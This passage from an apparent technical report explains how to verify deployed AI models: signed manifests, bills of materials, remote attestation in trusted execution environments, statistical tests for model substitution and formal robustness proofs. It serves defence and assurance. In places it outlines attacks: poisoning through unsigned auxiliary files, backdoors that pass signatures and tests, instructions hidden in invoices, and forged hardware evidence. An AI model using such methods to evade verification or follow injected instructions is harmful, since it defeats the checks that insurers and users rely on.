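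To verify the manifest, the insurer checks that the signature belongs to the expected supplier, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Verification fails if any hash differs. The insurer should also reject any file that is not on the list, because an attacker could otherwise add a file without changing the listed ones. CoSAI recommends verifying after the download and again just before the system loads the files. Many operators probably do neither. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that producers such as NVIDIA sign models, but enforcement on the serving side is still manual.

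Signing only a model's weights leaves the other files in the release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other auxiliary files that people often change after signing. The attack leaves the signature on the weights valid. According to the paper, signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

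### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the list and that nobody has altered the listed files since. It does not show that the model is safe, accurate or free of poisoned training data. If someone added false examples to the training set before the supplier signed the finished weights, the signature would still be valid.

CoSAI accepts that signing a model guarantees neither performance nor robustness, but it goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence". If a supplier signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature makes it harder for the supplier to deny that the file is its own.

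What a signature proves also depends on when the model is signed. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, so the signature cannot reveal tampering between training and publication. CoSAI therefore recommends signing once at the end of training and again at release. Model hubs sign even later. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has worked with Google's hub Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This is convenient but does not protect against an intruder on the author's own computer.

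Both hubs use the foundation's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature over a manifest that can list weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The format works with any type of model file, and according to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in NGC since March 2025 has an OMS signature. At its release, the format did not yet support custom fields for matters such as compliance. The claims agent's supplier can put its prompts and settings in the signed folder as ordinary files, and the attester can issue the test results as a separate signed document that includes the manifest's hash.

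### Bills of materials and build provenance

A manifest lets the insurer check whether two copies are the same. It is less useful when a researcher announces a flaw in a widely used software library and the insurer wants to know quickly whether its agent contains that library. Suppliers therefore provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists components with their versions, producers and dependencies.

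In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The contents fall into seven groups, which cover the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators, and they include a hash for each model and the data flows to outside services. This voluntary guidance supplements the general SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued on 29 July with partners in several countries, replaces the general list from 2021. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026), the new list applies to AI software and to software that customers use as an online service. A buyer can now cite both documents in a contract,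 though neither obliges a supplier to provide anything.

Build provenance records how someone built a component, from which inputs and on which machine. It matters for the €2,000 limit because a reviewer reads source code, but the server runs a program built from that code, and a compromised build machine could insert a different limit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines levels of protection for builds. Build level 1 requires a record of how the program was built. At level 2 a hosted build service signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build, and level 3 hardens the service against tampering during the build. The current version, 1.2, also has a track for source code. The supplier should aim for build level 3 for the payment software, because a claim stated without a percentage depends on that software.

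This record is often missing for models. Developers release weights at full precision, and other people then quantize them, storing each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized models in the GGUF format on the model hub Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained weights recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding behaviour used in the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for them.

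The conversion is still repeatable if one knows the details. Liu and Tsai took four repositories from one publisher and tried to recreate two files from each. Using only the model cards, they recreated one of the eight files. When they added the precision of each group of weights and a compiler setting for rounding, they matched seven of the files bit for bit on x86 processors. The setting matters because some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round twice. In one model, the two methods differed by only 0.06% on a standard measure of text prediction. But a verifier cannot tell from two different hashes whether the cause is a harmless rounding difference or a planted backdoor.

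An attester who tests the quantized file can hash that file. Recreating the file is necessary when the supplier also relies on the original developer's promises, because the signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover the converted copy. The supplier should then archive the calibration statistics used in the conversion, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed such statistics from the same text, none of the 186 entries were identical.

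### Parts that the supplier cannot freeze

Some parts of the claims agent change without the supplier's consent, or have to change for the agent to be useful. The supplier can pin such a part to an exact version and refuse any other, bound it by allowing changes within tested limits, or explicitly exclude it from the claim. The manifest should record which choice applies. Because the claim for version 4.2 lapses when any item in the manifest changes, the manifest must list a bounded part's limits as the item, and the claim lapses if the part exceeds them.

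If the supplier rents its language model and sends each letter to the provider over the internet, it has no weights to hash. A model card doesn't help because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. To pin the model, the supplier could switch to one it can download, but it would then have to run the hardware and might get weaker performance. It could also ask the provider for a signed hash, but would have to trust that hash unless the provider offers hardware proof of what it has loaded.

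Bounding changes to the model is cheaper. The contract requires notice of changes, and every morning the supplier sends the model the same 200 test letters and compares its decisions with those from August. This should reveal a replaced model, but the effects of a slight retraining could be lost in the normal variation between runs. If the provider refuses to give notice, the honest course may be to drop the 1% claim and attest only to the €2,000 limit, which holds whatever the model writes. The insurer would then remain exposed to any number of smaller wrongful payments.

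Providers often offer a general model name, which they redirect to newer versions, alongside dated names for fixed versions. The supplier should use the dated name wherever one exists. For a downloaded model, it can pin the exact revision, as Liu and Tsai did when they converted one developer's files from a named revision on Hugging Face. The supplier can also check the hash of a downloaded file, but it has to trust the provider that a dated name still refers to the same version.

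Pinning delays improvements, including security fixes, and a provider may retire the dated version before the attestation expires. The supplier could list two or three tested versions and allow the agent to use any of them, but this multiplies the testing. If the provider offers no version, the G7 group advises writing "unknown" in an SBOM. This is better than giving a general name that looks like a version, but it can't support a claim about a specific version.

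**Live retrieval data and memory.** ReversingLabs' *AI and transparency* warns that signatures over changing data quickly go out of date. The supplier could give the agent a hashed copy of the policy database each night, but the agent would find no policy for a customer who bought cover at nine in the morning and crashed at ten. Bounding the data works better here. The manifest can fix the database's fields, their maximum length and the accounts allowed to write to them, and the testers can plant hostile text in every field a customer can fill in.

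The memory file needs stricter limits because the agent writes to it after reading strangers' letters. One option is to restore a hashed starting file every night, so that a planted note lasts a day at most. But the reset would also erase useful notes, such as a record that the same dent appeared in a claim last month. An insurer that wants to keep such notes could let the agent store only fixed fields, such as a claim number and an image hash, with no free text. Excluding the memory from the attestation would be a poor choice, since an outsider can reach it by submitting a claim.

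**Third-party tools.** The agent may ask another company's service what a new bumper costs. That company can change both the service and the description that the model reads before using it, and changing the description has an effect like changing the prompt. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which does not cover identity, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The supplier can store the tested description and block the tool when the text differs, but the tool is then unavailable until someone has reviewed the change.

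A service can change while its description stays the same. To limit the damage, the supplier can add ordinary code that accepts only numbers within a plausible range, and the testers can replace the service with one that returns the worst values the code allows. If the code accepts bumper prices up to €1,500, a corrupted service can still raise every bumper estimate to that amount. The insurer has to decide whether to accept that loss or have a person check the estimates.

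## Proving that the attested system is the one running

The manifest identifies version 4.2 of the claims agent, but it can't show which version is running now. The supplier may have gone back to version 4.1 after a fault, or an intruder may have replaced the system prompt. Asking the server to hash its own files doesn't help, because altered software can return the hashes from the published manifest. In remote attestation, hardware signs a record of the loaded software with a key that the software cannot extract.

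### The steps of remote attestation

The usual names for the roles come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published as RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It describes an architecture but does not specify protocols. Its "attester" is the machine that produces evidence about itself. Here that machine is called "the server" to avoid confusion with the person or body that issues a statement about requirements. A verifier checks the server's evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. The insurer is the relying party and may also run the verifier.

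Suppose the supplier runs the claims agent on a rented server inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host operator is not meant to read or alter. Before sending a batch of letters, the insurer goes through these steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server collects its measurements, the hashes of what it has loaded. Typically, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can hash the application.
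3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signed record is the evidence.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects from the approved version.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases a key that the agent needs, for example to decrypt its weights or the letters.

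The nonce prevents the server from replaying old evidence. It proves that the hardware signed the record after the challenge, but the measurements inside may date from the last restart. If an attacker has since taken over the running agent through a bug, the boot measurements will still match. Birkholz and colleagues note that the server's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence. The relying party therefore has to decide how old the evidence may be. Timestamps are an alternative to nonces, but many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

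Someone has to calculate the reference values from the approved files, because the manifest lists files while the hardware often records a single hash for a whole boot image or a chain of events. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes a security company's attempt to do this on Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The engineers built a system image and matched one of the boot registers exactly. They also reproduced the firmware's measurement with a Google tool, but left out another register because variable start-up events make it harder to predict.

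The weights must be measured separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a generic program inside the TEE that can load many models. This is sensible because the program rarely has to change, but its hash doesn't identify the model. The program must therefore hash the weights, the system prompt and the settings, and add the result to the signed evidence. Intel's TDX provides a 64-byte field for such data. The verifier can trust this hash only because it has already checked the program that computed it.

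The insurer can enforce the check by encrypting its letters and releasing the key only to an approved version. Version 4.1 then can't read the letters, even if nobody notices that it failed the check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a workflow of this kind. A program inside the protected virtual machine collects the evidence and sends it to a key broker, which has an attestation service check it, if necessary with help from Intel or NVIDIA. If the check succeeds, the broker issues a token, which the program exchanges for the key.

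Anyone who can edit the release policy can bypass these protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner who keeps the decryption key in a cloud provider's key service. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the policy and decrypt the weights without a TEE. The owner could instead run its own key server or put the key service inside the TEE, but both are harder to build. An attacker can also start an old version of an approved program that has a known flaw and use it to obtain keys, if nobody has revoked that version's reference values.

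### Binding the processor, the GPU and the encryption key

Large language models usually run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. The processor's evidence does not by itself show whether the GPU is genuine, runs the expected firmware and has debugging switched off. Some GPUs, including the H100, can therefore produce signed evidence about themselves.

Two valid reports do not prove that the two chips are working together. A dishonest operator could present evidence from a well-configured processor and a well-configured GPU in another rack, then run the model on a third chip whose memory the operator can read. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes. For a device with several parts, they propose that a lead part collect evidence from the others and add its own evidence about how the parts fit together.

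*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential language-model services on commercially available hardware, applies this idea to an Intel processor and an H100 GPU. Software in the protected virtual machine collects a report from each and sends both to Intel's verification service, which returns one signed token covering them. The processor and GPU also set up an encrypted session so that the host can't read the data passing between them. The relying party still has to trust that the software in the virtual machine took the GPU report from the GPU it uses. The relying party can check that software by its measurement, so the processor's evidence has to come first.

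The evidence doesn't include every relevant setting. CENSUS found that after each restart, the virtual machine had to switch the GPU to a "ready" state before the GPU would accept work. This is a useful safeguard on the machine itself, but the attestation report did not include the state, so a remote verifier can't confirm it.

The server's encryption key must also be bound to the evidence. Otherwise, an intruder between the insurer and the server could forward the server's genuine evidence but replace the server's public key with its own. The insurer would accept the evidence and encrypt its letters for the intruder. In *OpenPcc*, the server creates its key pair inside the TEE, and the processor's report includes a hash of the public key combined with the verifier's nonce. The client recomputes this hash before it sends anything and can detect a substituted key because the hashes would differ.

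For older accelerators without such features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a weaker option, which is to attach the accelerator to the processor's TEE so that no other software can reach it. They warn that this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their design also doesn't cover the connections between several accelerators. A supplier whose model needs eight GPUs should therefore ask the hardware vendor for evidence about all eight and the links between them.

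### Attestable Audits: running the test inside the hardware

Remote attestation proves what is running, but the test results are produced separately. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) link the two by running the test inside a TEE. Their protocol also keeps the developer's weights hidden from the auditor, and the auditor's test questions hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. Both can encrypt their material for a TEE that neither can look into.

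The protocol has a preparation stage, an audit stage and a serving stage. Preparation is optional and exists because some TEEs are too small for the full model. The TEE starts from a published image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer checks this evidence, encrypts the model M and sends it. The TEE decrypts M, quantizes it to produce a smaller model M<sub>q</sub>, and hashes both. It then publishes a signed record in a public log, stating that the model with hash h(M<sub>q</sub>) came from the model with hash h(M).

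For the audit, the developer sends M<sub>q</sub> to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the audit code and the test data. The audit code runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that prevents malicious code from interfering with the measurements, and produces one aggregated result R. The TEE publishes R with a signed record that is supposed to bind R to the hashes of the model and the audit.

The paper's pseudocode, however, passes the hashes of the model and the audit to the signing function but leaves out R, which the TEE publishes separately. If a programmer followed it literally, someone could replace the real score with a better one and still show a genuine signature. The paper's text clearly indicates that R should be signed too, so the correction is easy, but an attester who reviews an implementation should check exactly what the hardware signs.

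In the serving stage, another TEE downloads the earlier records and includes them in its own evidence. It refuses to continue if the hash of the loaded model doesn't match them. A user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives the answer x, with a signature over the following data:

```
hash(M) || p || x || R
```

The two bars mean that the items are joined end to end. A user who receives a harmful answer could later show a regulator which model gave it and what score that model had. Each session runs in a fresh TEE, so nothing from one user's prompt remains for the next user.

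Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, without a GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, at 4 bits per weight. For each of three benchmarks, they ran 500 prompts in the enclave and compared the results with two runs on ordinary processors and one on a GPU, where the model used 16 bits per weight.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
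|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's text gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price because it required a larger machine.

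For a small audit, time matters more than money. Suppose the claims agent has to process 1.5 million tokens, or 300 for each of 5,000 letters. At the measured rates, this would take a little over nine days and cost $87 in the enclave, compared with about two hours and $1.80 on the GPU. An insurer could afford the $87, but a supplier that wants to release an urgent fix may not be able to wait nine days.

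The enclave does not appear to have reduced accuracy. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% outside it, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute these small differences to random sampling. They attribute the gap between the compressed model and the GPU run, which scored 58.9%, to the compressed model's lower precision and a different limit on input length. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read may also explain part of the gap, because the enclave run scored 57.4% without them.

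### What the audit of a compressed model proves

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model M while convincing others that the audit of the quantized model M<sub>q</sub> is a "valid approximation", but the signed records prove only that M<sub>q</sub> came from M and obtained the result R. Concluding that M would also obtain R requires assuming that quantization leaves the tested property unchanged, which no hash or signature can establish.

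In the prototype, accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points between the enclave and the GPU, while the share of toxic responses was similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Whether a result carries over may thus depend on what the audit measures. The error could also go in either direction. For example, a compressed claims agent that follows its operator's instructions less reliably may also miss instructions that a fraudster hides in an invoice, and would then look safer in an injection test than the full model the insurer uses.

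The simplest remedy is to audit the same weights that the supplier serves. The protocol allows this because users can query M<sub>q</sub> as well as M, and a TEE that includes a GPU may remove the need for compression. If the supplier audits a smaller model but serves the full one, the attestation should include both hashes and present R as a result for the smaller model.

The audit must also cover the rest of the agent. If the auditor tests the bare model and the supplier then adds a system prompt and a payment tool, the serving record still contains the right hash for M. The supplier could hash the weights, prompt, filters and settings as one package. The payment tool needs separate evidence if it runs on another machine, because the insurer relies on the tool's €2,000 limit as much as on the model.

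### Services that already use or propose this evidence

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to process Apple Intelligence requests in the cloud while keeping them private. This requires much the same evidence that an insurer needs to identify a version. According to *OpenPcc*, the servers prove their state through Apple's own hardware, and Apple publishes the server images in a transparency log for outsiders to inspect. Such a log makes it harder to secretly prepare a special version for one customer. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple's servers.

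Apple runs the service, makes the chips and operates the certificate authority that vouches for them. *OpenPcc* criticises this because the user has no independent party to rely on if Apple's hardware has a flaw or an insider abuses it. The evidence resembles what conformity assessment calls a supplier's declaration, even though the mathematics behind it is sound. The sources disagree about how far outsiders can check the software. Schnabl and colleagues compare Apple's system with their own, in which anyone can rebuild the environment, whereas *OpenPcc* reports that Apple has published only part of the source code and build process. *OpenPcc*'s account is more specific, and if it is right, outsiders can inspect the software images but can't reproduce them.

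Pattern Labs and Anthropic's document sets out principles for a confidential service and does not describe one in operation. Its advice on builds is useful because, as with the payment software, reading the source code does not show what the compiled program contains. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the same source and compares the hashes. This connects the code a reviewer has read to the measurement the hardware signs. Where an exact rebuild isn't possible, the parties can analyse the compiled program or use one that a third party has built and checked.

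*OpenPcc* has a working prototype, and its overheads are far smaller than those of Attestable Audits because it uses a GPU. The researchers ran Llama-3 8B at 16 bits on one H100 and compared it with a similar service with all hardware protection switched off. The median increase in waiting time before the first token was 6.73%, and the largest was 28.9%, for a single short prompt. The median loss in the speed of later tokens was 3.78%. These figures come from one machine, a fairly small model and 50 requests per setting, so a supplier with a larger model should measure its own overhead.

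Collecting and checking the evidence took about two seconds. The client can reuse the result for several minutes, so the average time added per request falls to about 22 milliseconds if it sends 100 requests in that period. A client reusing a result would still notice if the supplier restarted the server with different software, because the private key is lost at a restart and the new server can't decrypt messages meant for the old one. However, an attack on the running software could last until the next restart, since even fresh evidence might not reveal it.

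An insurer would need a stricter policy than that of the prototype's client, which accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate" and does not include a hash of the model's weights in its listed checks. Leaving out the hash is understandable in a system built for privacy, because a different model in the same protected environment need not leak a prompt. But if the claims agent runs on a different model, its test results no longer apply. The comparison of rival services in *OpenPcc* also needs some care, because it gives its own design full marks on all seven criteria. It also gives Google's service full marks for separating the operator from the root of trust, although the text criticises Google for not doing so.

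The evidence can also cover individual decisions. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a signed record for each application to a funding agency. The record links the hash of the original document, the hash of a cleaned version, the measurements of the model and scoring rules, and the output. An insurer could give policyholders a similar record. If the agent refused a claim, the record would help the policyholder establish which version refused it and whether it read the whole letter. The cleaning takes place outside the TEE, so an auditor should repeat it from the original file. Bicakci stresses that the record does not show that the decision was right.

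### What the relying party has to trust

Remote attestation replaces trust in the server's operator with trust in several other parties and conditions.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The chip maker protects its keys | Someone can sign false evidence that passes every check |
| The chip's firmware measures correctly | Altered software receives the hash of approved software |
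| The verification service is honest and careful | The relying party receives a favourable result for a bad server |
| The reference values belong to the tested version | The check succeeds for a version that nobody tested |
| The program in the TEE matches its reviewed source | A hidden function leaks data or reports the wrong hash for the weights |
| Nobody attacks the server physically | An attacker may read protected memory or obtain a signing key |

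Some of these assumptions are hard for an outsider to check. CENSUS could reproduce the firmware's measurement but could not read all of its source code. CENSUS also notes that Intel holds the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so Intel could certify a different attestation key. It advises clients to check the measurements themselves instead of relying only on the service's verdict. This protects them against a careless verification service but not against someone who can sign false evidence, because a forger would fill in the expected measurements.

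Physical access is a serious weakness. Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access, but they also cite BadRAM, published in 2025, as an attack that a TEE's owner may have to respond to. AMD responded to it with firmware updates. TEE.fail, another attack published in 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors and use them to forge evidence. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. GPU evidence gives little protection when the processor's evidence can be forged, because the relying party depends on the processor's evidence to know which software collected the GPU evidence.

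A relying party should treat these replies differently. If a firmware update fixes a flaw, the verifier can require the updated version. Accepting an "OutOfDate" processor is risky because it may lack the fix. If no update is coming, the server's location matters, because a supplier that keeps the server in its own basement has both physical access and a motive to hide a change of version. The insurer should prefer a data centre that the supplier's staff can't enter, and the attestation should include the assumption that no physical tampering occurs there.

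Birkholz and colleagues add that a verifier can accept evidence only from machines whose keys it has on a list, rather than from every machine the manufacturer vouches for. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere could not then be used to impersonate the claims agent's server.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from different vendors, so that each relying party can choose which result to trust. A forged result from one TEE would then stand out against the others. But every TEE receives the weights and the test questions, so a single broken one can leak both, which makes this arrangement better suited to an open model than a secret one.

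The approved software can still have faults even if every assumption holds. NVIDIA says that its design does not protect against vulnerabilities in the application, and that an operator can always refuse to run a workload or shut it down. An instruction hidden in an invoice works just as well on an agent inside a TEE, because the agent reads the invoice in plain text.

### Checking a model without a TEE

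The hospital may not need remote attestation. If it runs the X-ray classifier on its own computers, its staff can hash the installed files and compare them with the manifest. Verification is harder when someone else runs the model and offers no hardware evidence, as with a claims agent whose supplier rents a language model over the internet. The supplier can test statistically whether the provider has substituted another model, or ask for a cryptographic proof that each answer came from the agreed model.

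The daily comparison of 200 test letters with August's decisions is a simple test of the first kind. Such a test works best on borderline inputs, because two models that both approve an obvious claim every time give the tester no information. Suppose the attested version approved a certain doubtful claim in half of a very large number of runs, so p₀ = 0.50, and a substitute would approve it with probability p₁. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the substitute, the tester needs roughly this many runs:

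```
n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²
```

The tester needs about 194 runs if the substitute approves the claim 60% of the time and about 4,900 if it approves the claim 52% of the time, because a difference one-fifth as large requires about 25 times as many runs. A practical test would spread the runs over many letters, since a substitute may behave the same as the attested system on any one of them.

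The supplier can run such a test without the provider's help or special hardware, which is the test's main advantage over remote attestation. But a provider that recognises the test letters can send them to the old model and everything else to a cheaper one, so the letters must look like ordinary claims and arrive among them. The test also can't prove that two models are identical, because a copy with a backdoor that reacts only to one rare phrase would give the usual answers to every test letter. A change in the results may also have a harmless cause, such as a new sampling setting. The supplier should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to suspend the attestation and investigate, and a passed test only as some evidence that no large change has occurred.

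A zero-knowledge proof gives much stronger evidence. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a list of arithmetic conditions and produces a proof that the committed weights and the input lead to the stated output. The supplier can verify the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The proof doesn't depend on a chip maker keeping a signing key secret, and physical access to the server doesn't help an attacker forge a proof.

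Bicakci considers such proofs to require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, but gives no measurements. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the provider may have to convert the model's weights first. The proof then applies to the converted model, and the attester has to test that version. Otherwise, the tested model differs from the one running, as with the compressed model in Attestable Audits.

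Contracts for rented language models therefore cannot yet realistically require zero-knowledge proofs. A small image classifier is a better candidate because it needs much less computation, and a clinic that sends its X-rays to an outside service may be able to wait for a proof. The service would still need to commit to the weights before the tests begin, because otherwise the proof would only show that some fixed model produced the score.

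## Proving robustness mathematically

A proof can cover every input in a region, while a test can only try some of them. Suppose the X-ray classifier flags an image, and the vendor runs 10,000 trials, each adding random noise to that image, without losing the flag. A particular pattern of noise may still remove the flag, but random trials would almost never produce that pattern. Verification tools can sometimes rule out such a pattern by calculating with the network's weights. Researchers call the resulting guarantee a certificate, although it has nothing to do with certification bodies.

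### Local robustness

The property that tools most often prove is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input x′ within that distance the same class as x:

```
for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i:   f(x′) = f(x)
```

The index i runs over the numbers in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel. If brightness has 256 levels between 0 and 1, then ε = 1/255 lets each pixel become one level lighter or darker, or stay the same. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has about 3^262,144 such neighbours, a number with some 125,000 digits, so nobody can test them one by one. The property is one of stability, so proving it does not show that the class is correct.

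The standard for this kind of work is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It describes three steps: the developer models the system precisely, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A stability criterion must specify the input range, the output range and the expected property. The question can be closed ("does the class stay the same for perturbations within ε?") or open ("how large is the largest stable region?"). The standard covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, but the attester still has to choose ε and justify it.

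A method is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. An attester can accept an incomplete method, because an inconclusive result misleads nobody, but a "proof" from an unsound method does not establish the property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool called SobolBox that samples inputs and searches for the network's extreme outputs. If the extremes it finds look safe, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they belong with test results rather than proofs.

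Complete verification takes a lot of computation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Most tools for large networks are therefore sound but incomplete.

### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero.

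```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
m  = h1 + h2 − 1
```

The network outputs class A if the margin m is above zero and class B otherwise. At x = (1, 0), both h1 and h2 equal 1, so m = 1 and the class is A.

Now let each input change by up to ε = 0.2, so that x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2. The smallest possible value of both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both are therefore always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and m is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. These few arithmetic steps prove that the network chooses class A for all the infinitely many inputs in the square.

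With ε = 0.3, x1 can fall to 0.7 and x2 can reach 0.3 in either direction. The smallest value of each sum is now 0.4, so the bound on m is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't settle whether m can fall below zero. In fact m stays positive, because both sums are positive and m therefore equals (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1, or 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 0.4.

The interval method gave a worse answer because it bounds each neuron separately, even though both receive the same x2. h1 is smallest when x2 = 0.3 and h2 is smallest when x2 = −0.3, so no single input minimizes both. In a network with many layers, this error grows from layer to layer, and interval bounds soon become too loose to prove anything unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

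### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

One remedy is to keep track of where each variation comes from. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points one can reach from a centre by moving along several fixed directions, each by a factor between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.3, the inputs become x1 = 1 + 0.3a and x2 = 0.3b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. Then:

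```
h1 = 1 + 0.3a − 0.3b
h2 = 1 + 0.3a + 0.3b
m  = 1 + 0.6a
```

The b terms cancel, and the smallest value of m is 0.4, which is the exact answer. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues used this idea to build AI², an analyser for image networks, as *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes.

Zonotopes are no longer exact when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. This happens with ε = 0.6, where x1 − x2 ranges from −0.2 to 2.2. A tool can enclose the bent function between straight lines, which are easy to carry through the next layer. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower limit for ReLU(z), but some slopes give much better bounds than others. Using α = 0 for both neurons gives a lower bound on m of −1, while α = 1 gives 2·x1 − 1, which is at least −0.2. α-CROWN adjusts these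 slopes automatically to get the best bound it can.

Here the better bound still fails to prove robustness, because the network is not robust within this distance. At the input (0.4, 0), which is within 0.6 of the original, m is exactly −0.2 and the class changes to B. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network once.

Another remedy, branch-and-bound, divides the problem and bounds each part separately. For ε = 0.3 again, with plain intervals, the square can be split in two at x2 = 0. In the half where x2 lies between 0 and 0.3, the smallest value of x1 − x2 is still 0.4, but the smallest value of x1 + x2 rises to 0.7, so m is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so one split turns an inconclusive result into a proof. Splitting each half again along x2 raises the bound to 0.25, and further splits bring it as close to 0.4 as one likes.

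An image has too many pixels to split like this. Tools for larger networks instead split on the neurons, treating positive and negative inputs to a neuron as separate cases. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, and a solver can find its exact minimum. This makes the method complete, but 50 undecided neurons can lead to as many as 2^50 cases, about a thousand trillion. Good bounds settle most cases before the tool has to split them.

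### What current tools can verify

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has only 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, and recommends one of five turn advisories. The ten properties usually verified cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than just the inputs close to one test case. Such global properties can be defined because every input has a physical meaning. ISO/IEC give air-traffic collision avoidance as an example of a domain where they make sense, and consider them harder to define where single inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own.

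When researchers first tried to verify these properties, verification took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each counterexample is a specific flight situation in which a network breaks the property, and is at least as useful to a developer as a proof.

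The competition, VNN-COMP, runs every year on standard hardware. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported for the year before. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150, so guessing doesn't pay. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines slope adjustment with branch-and-bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results on seven of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

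| Networks | Parameters each | Time per question | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
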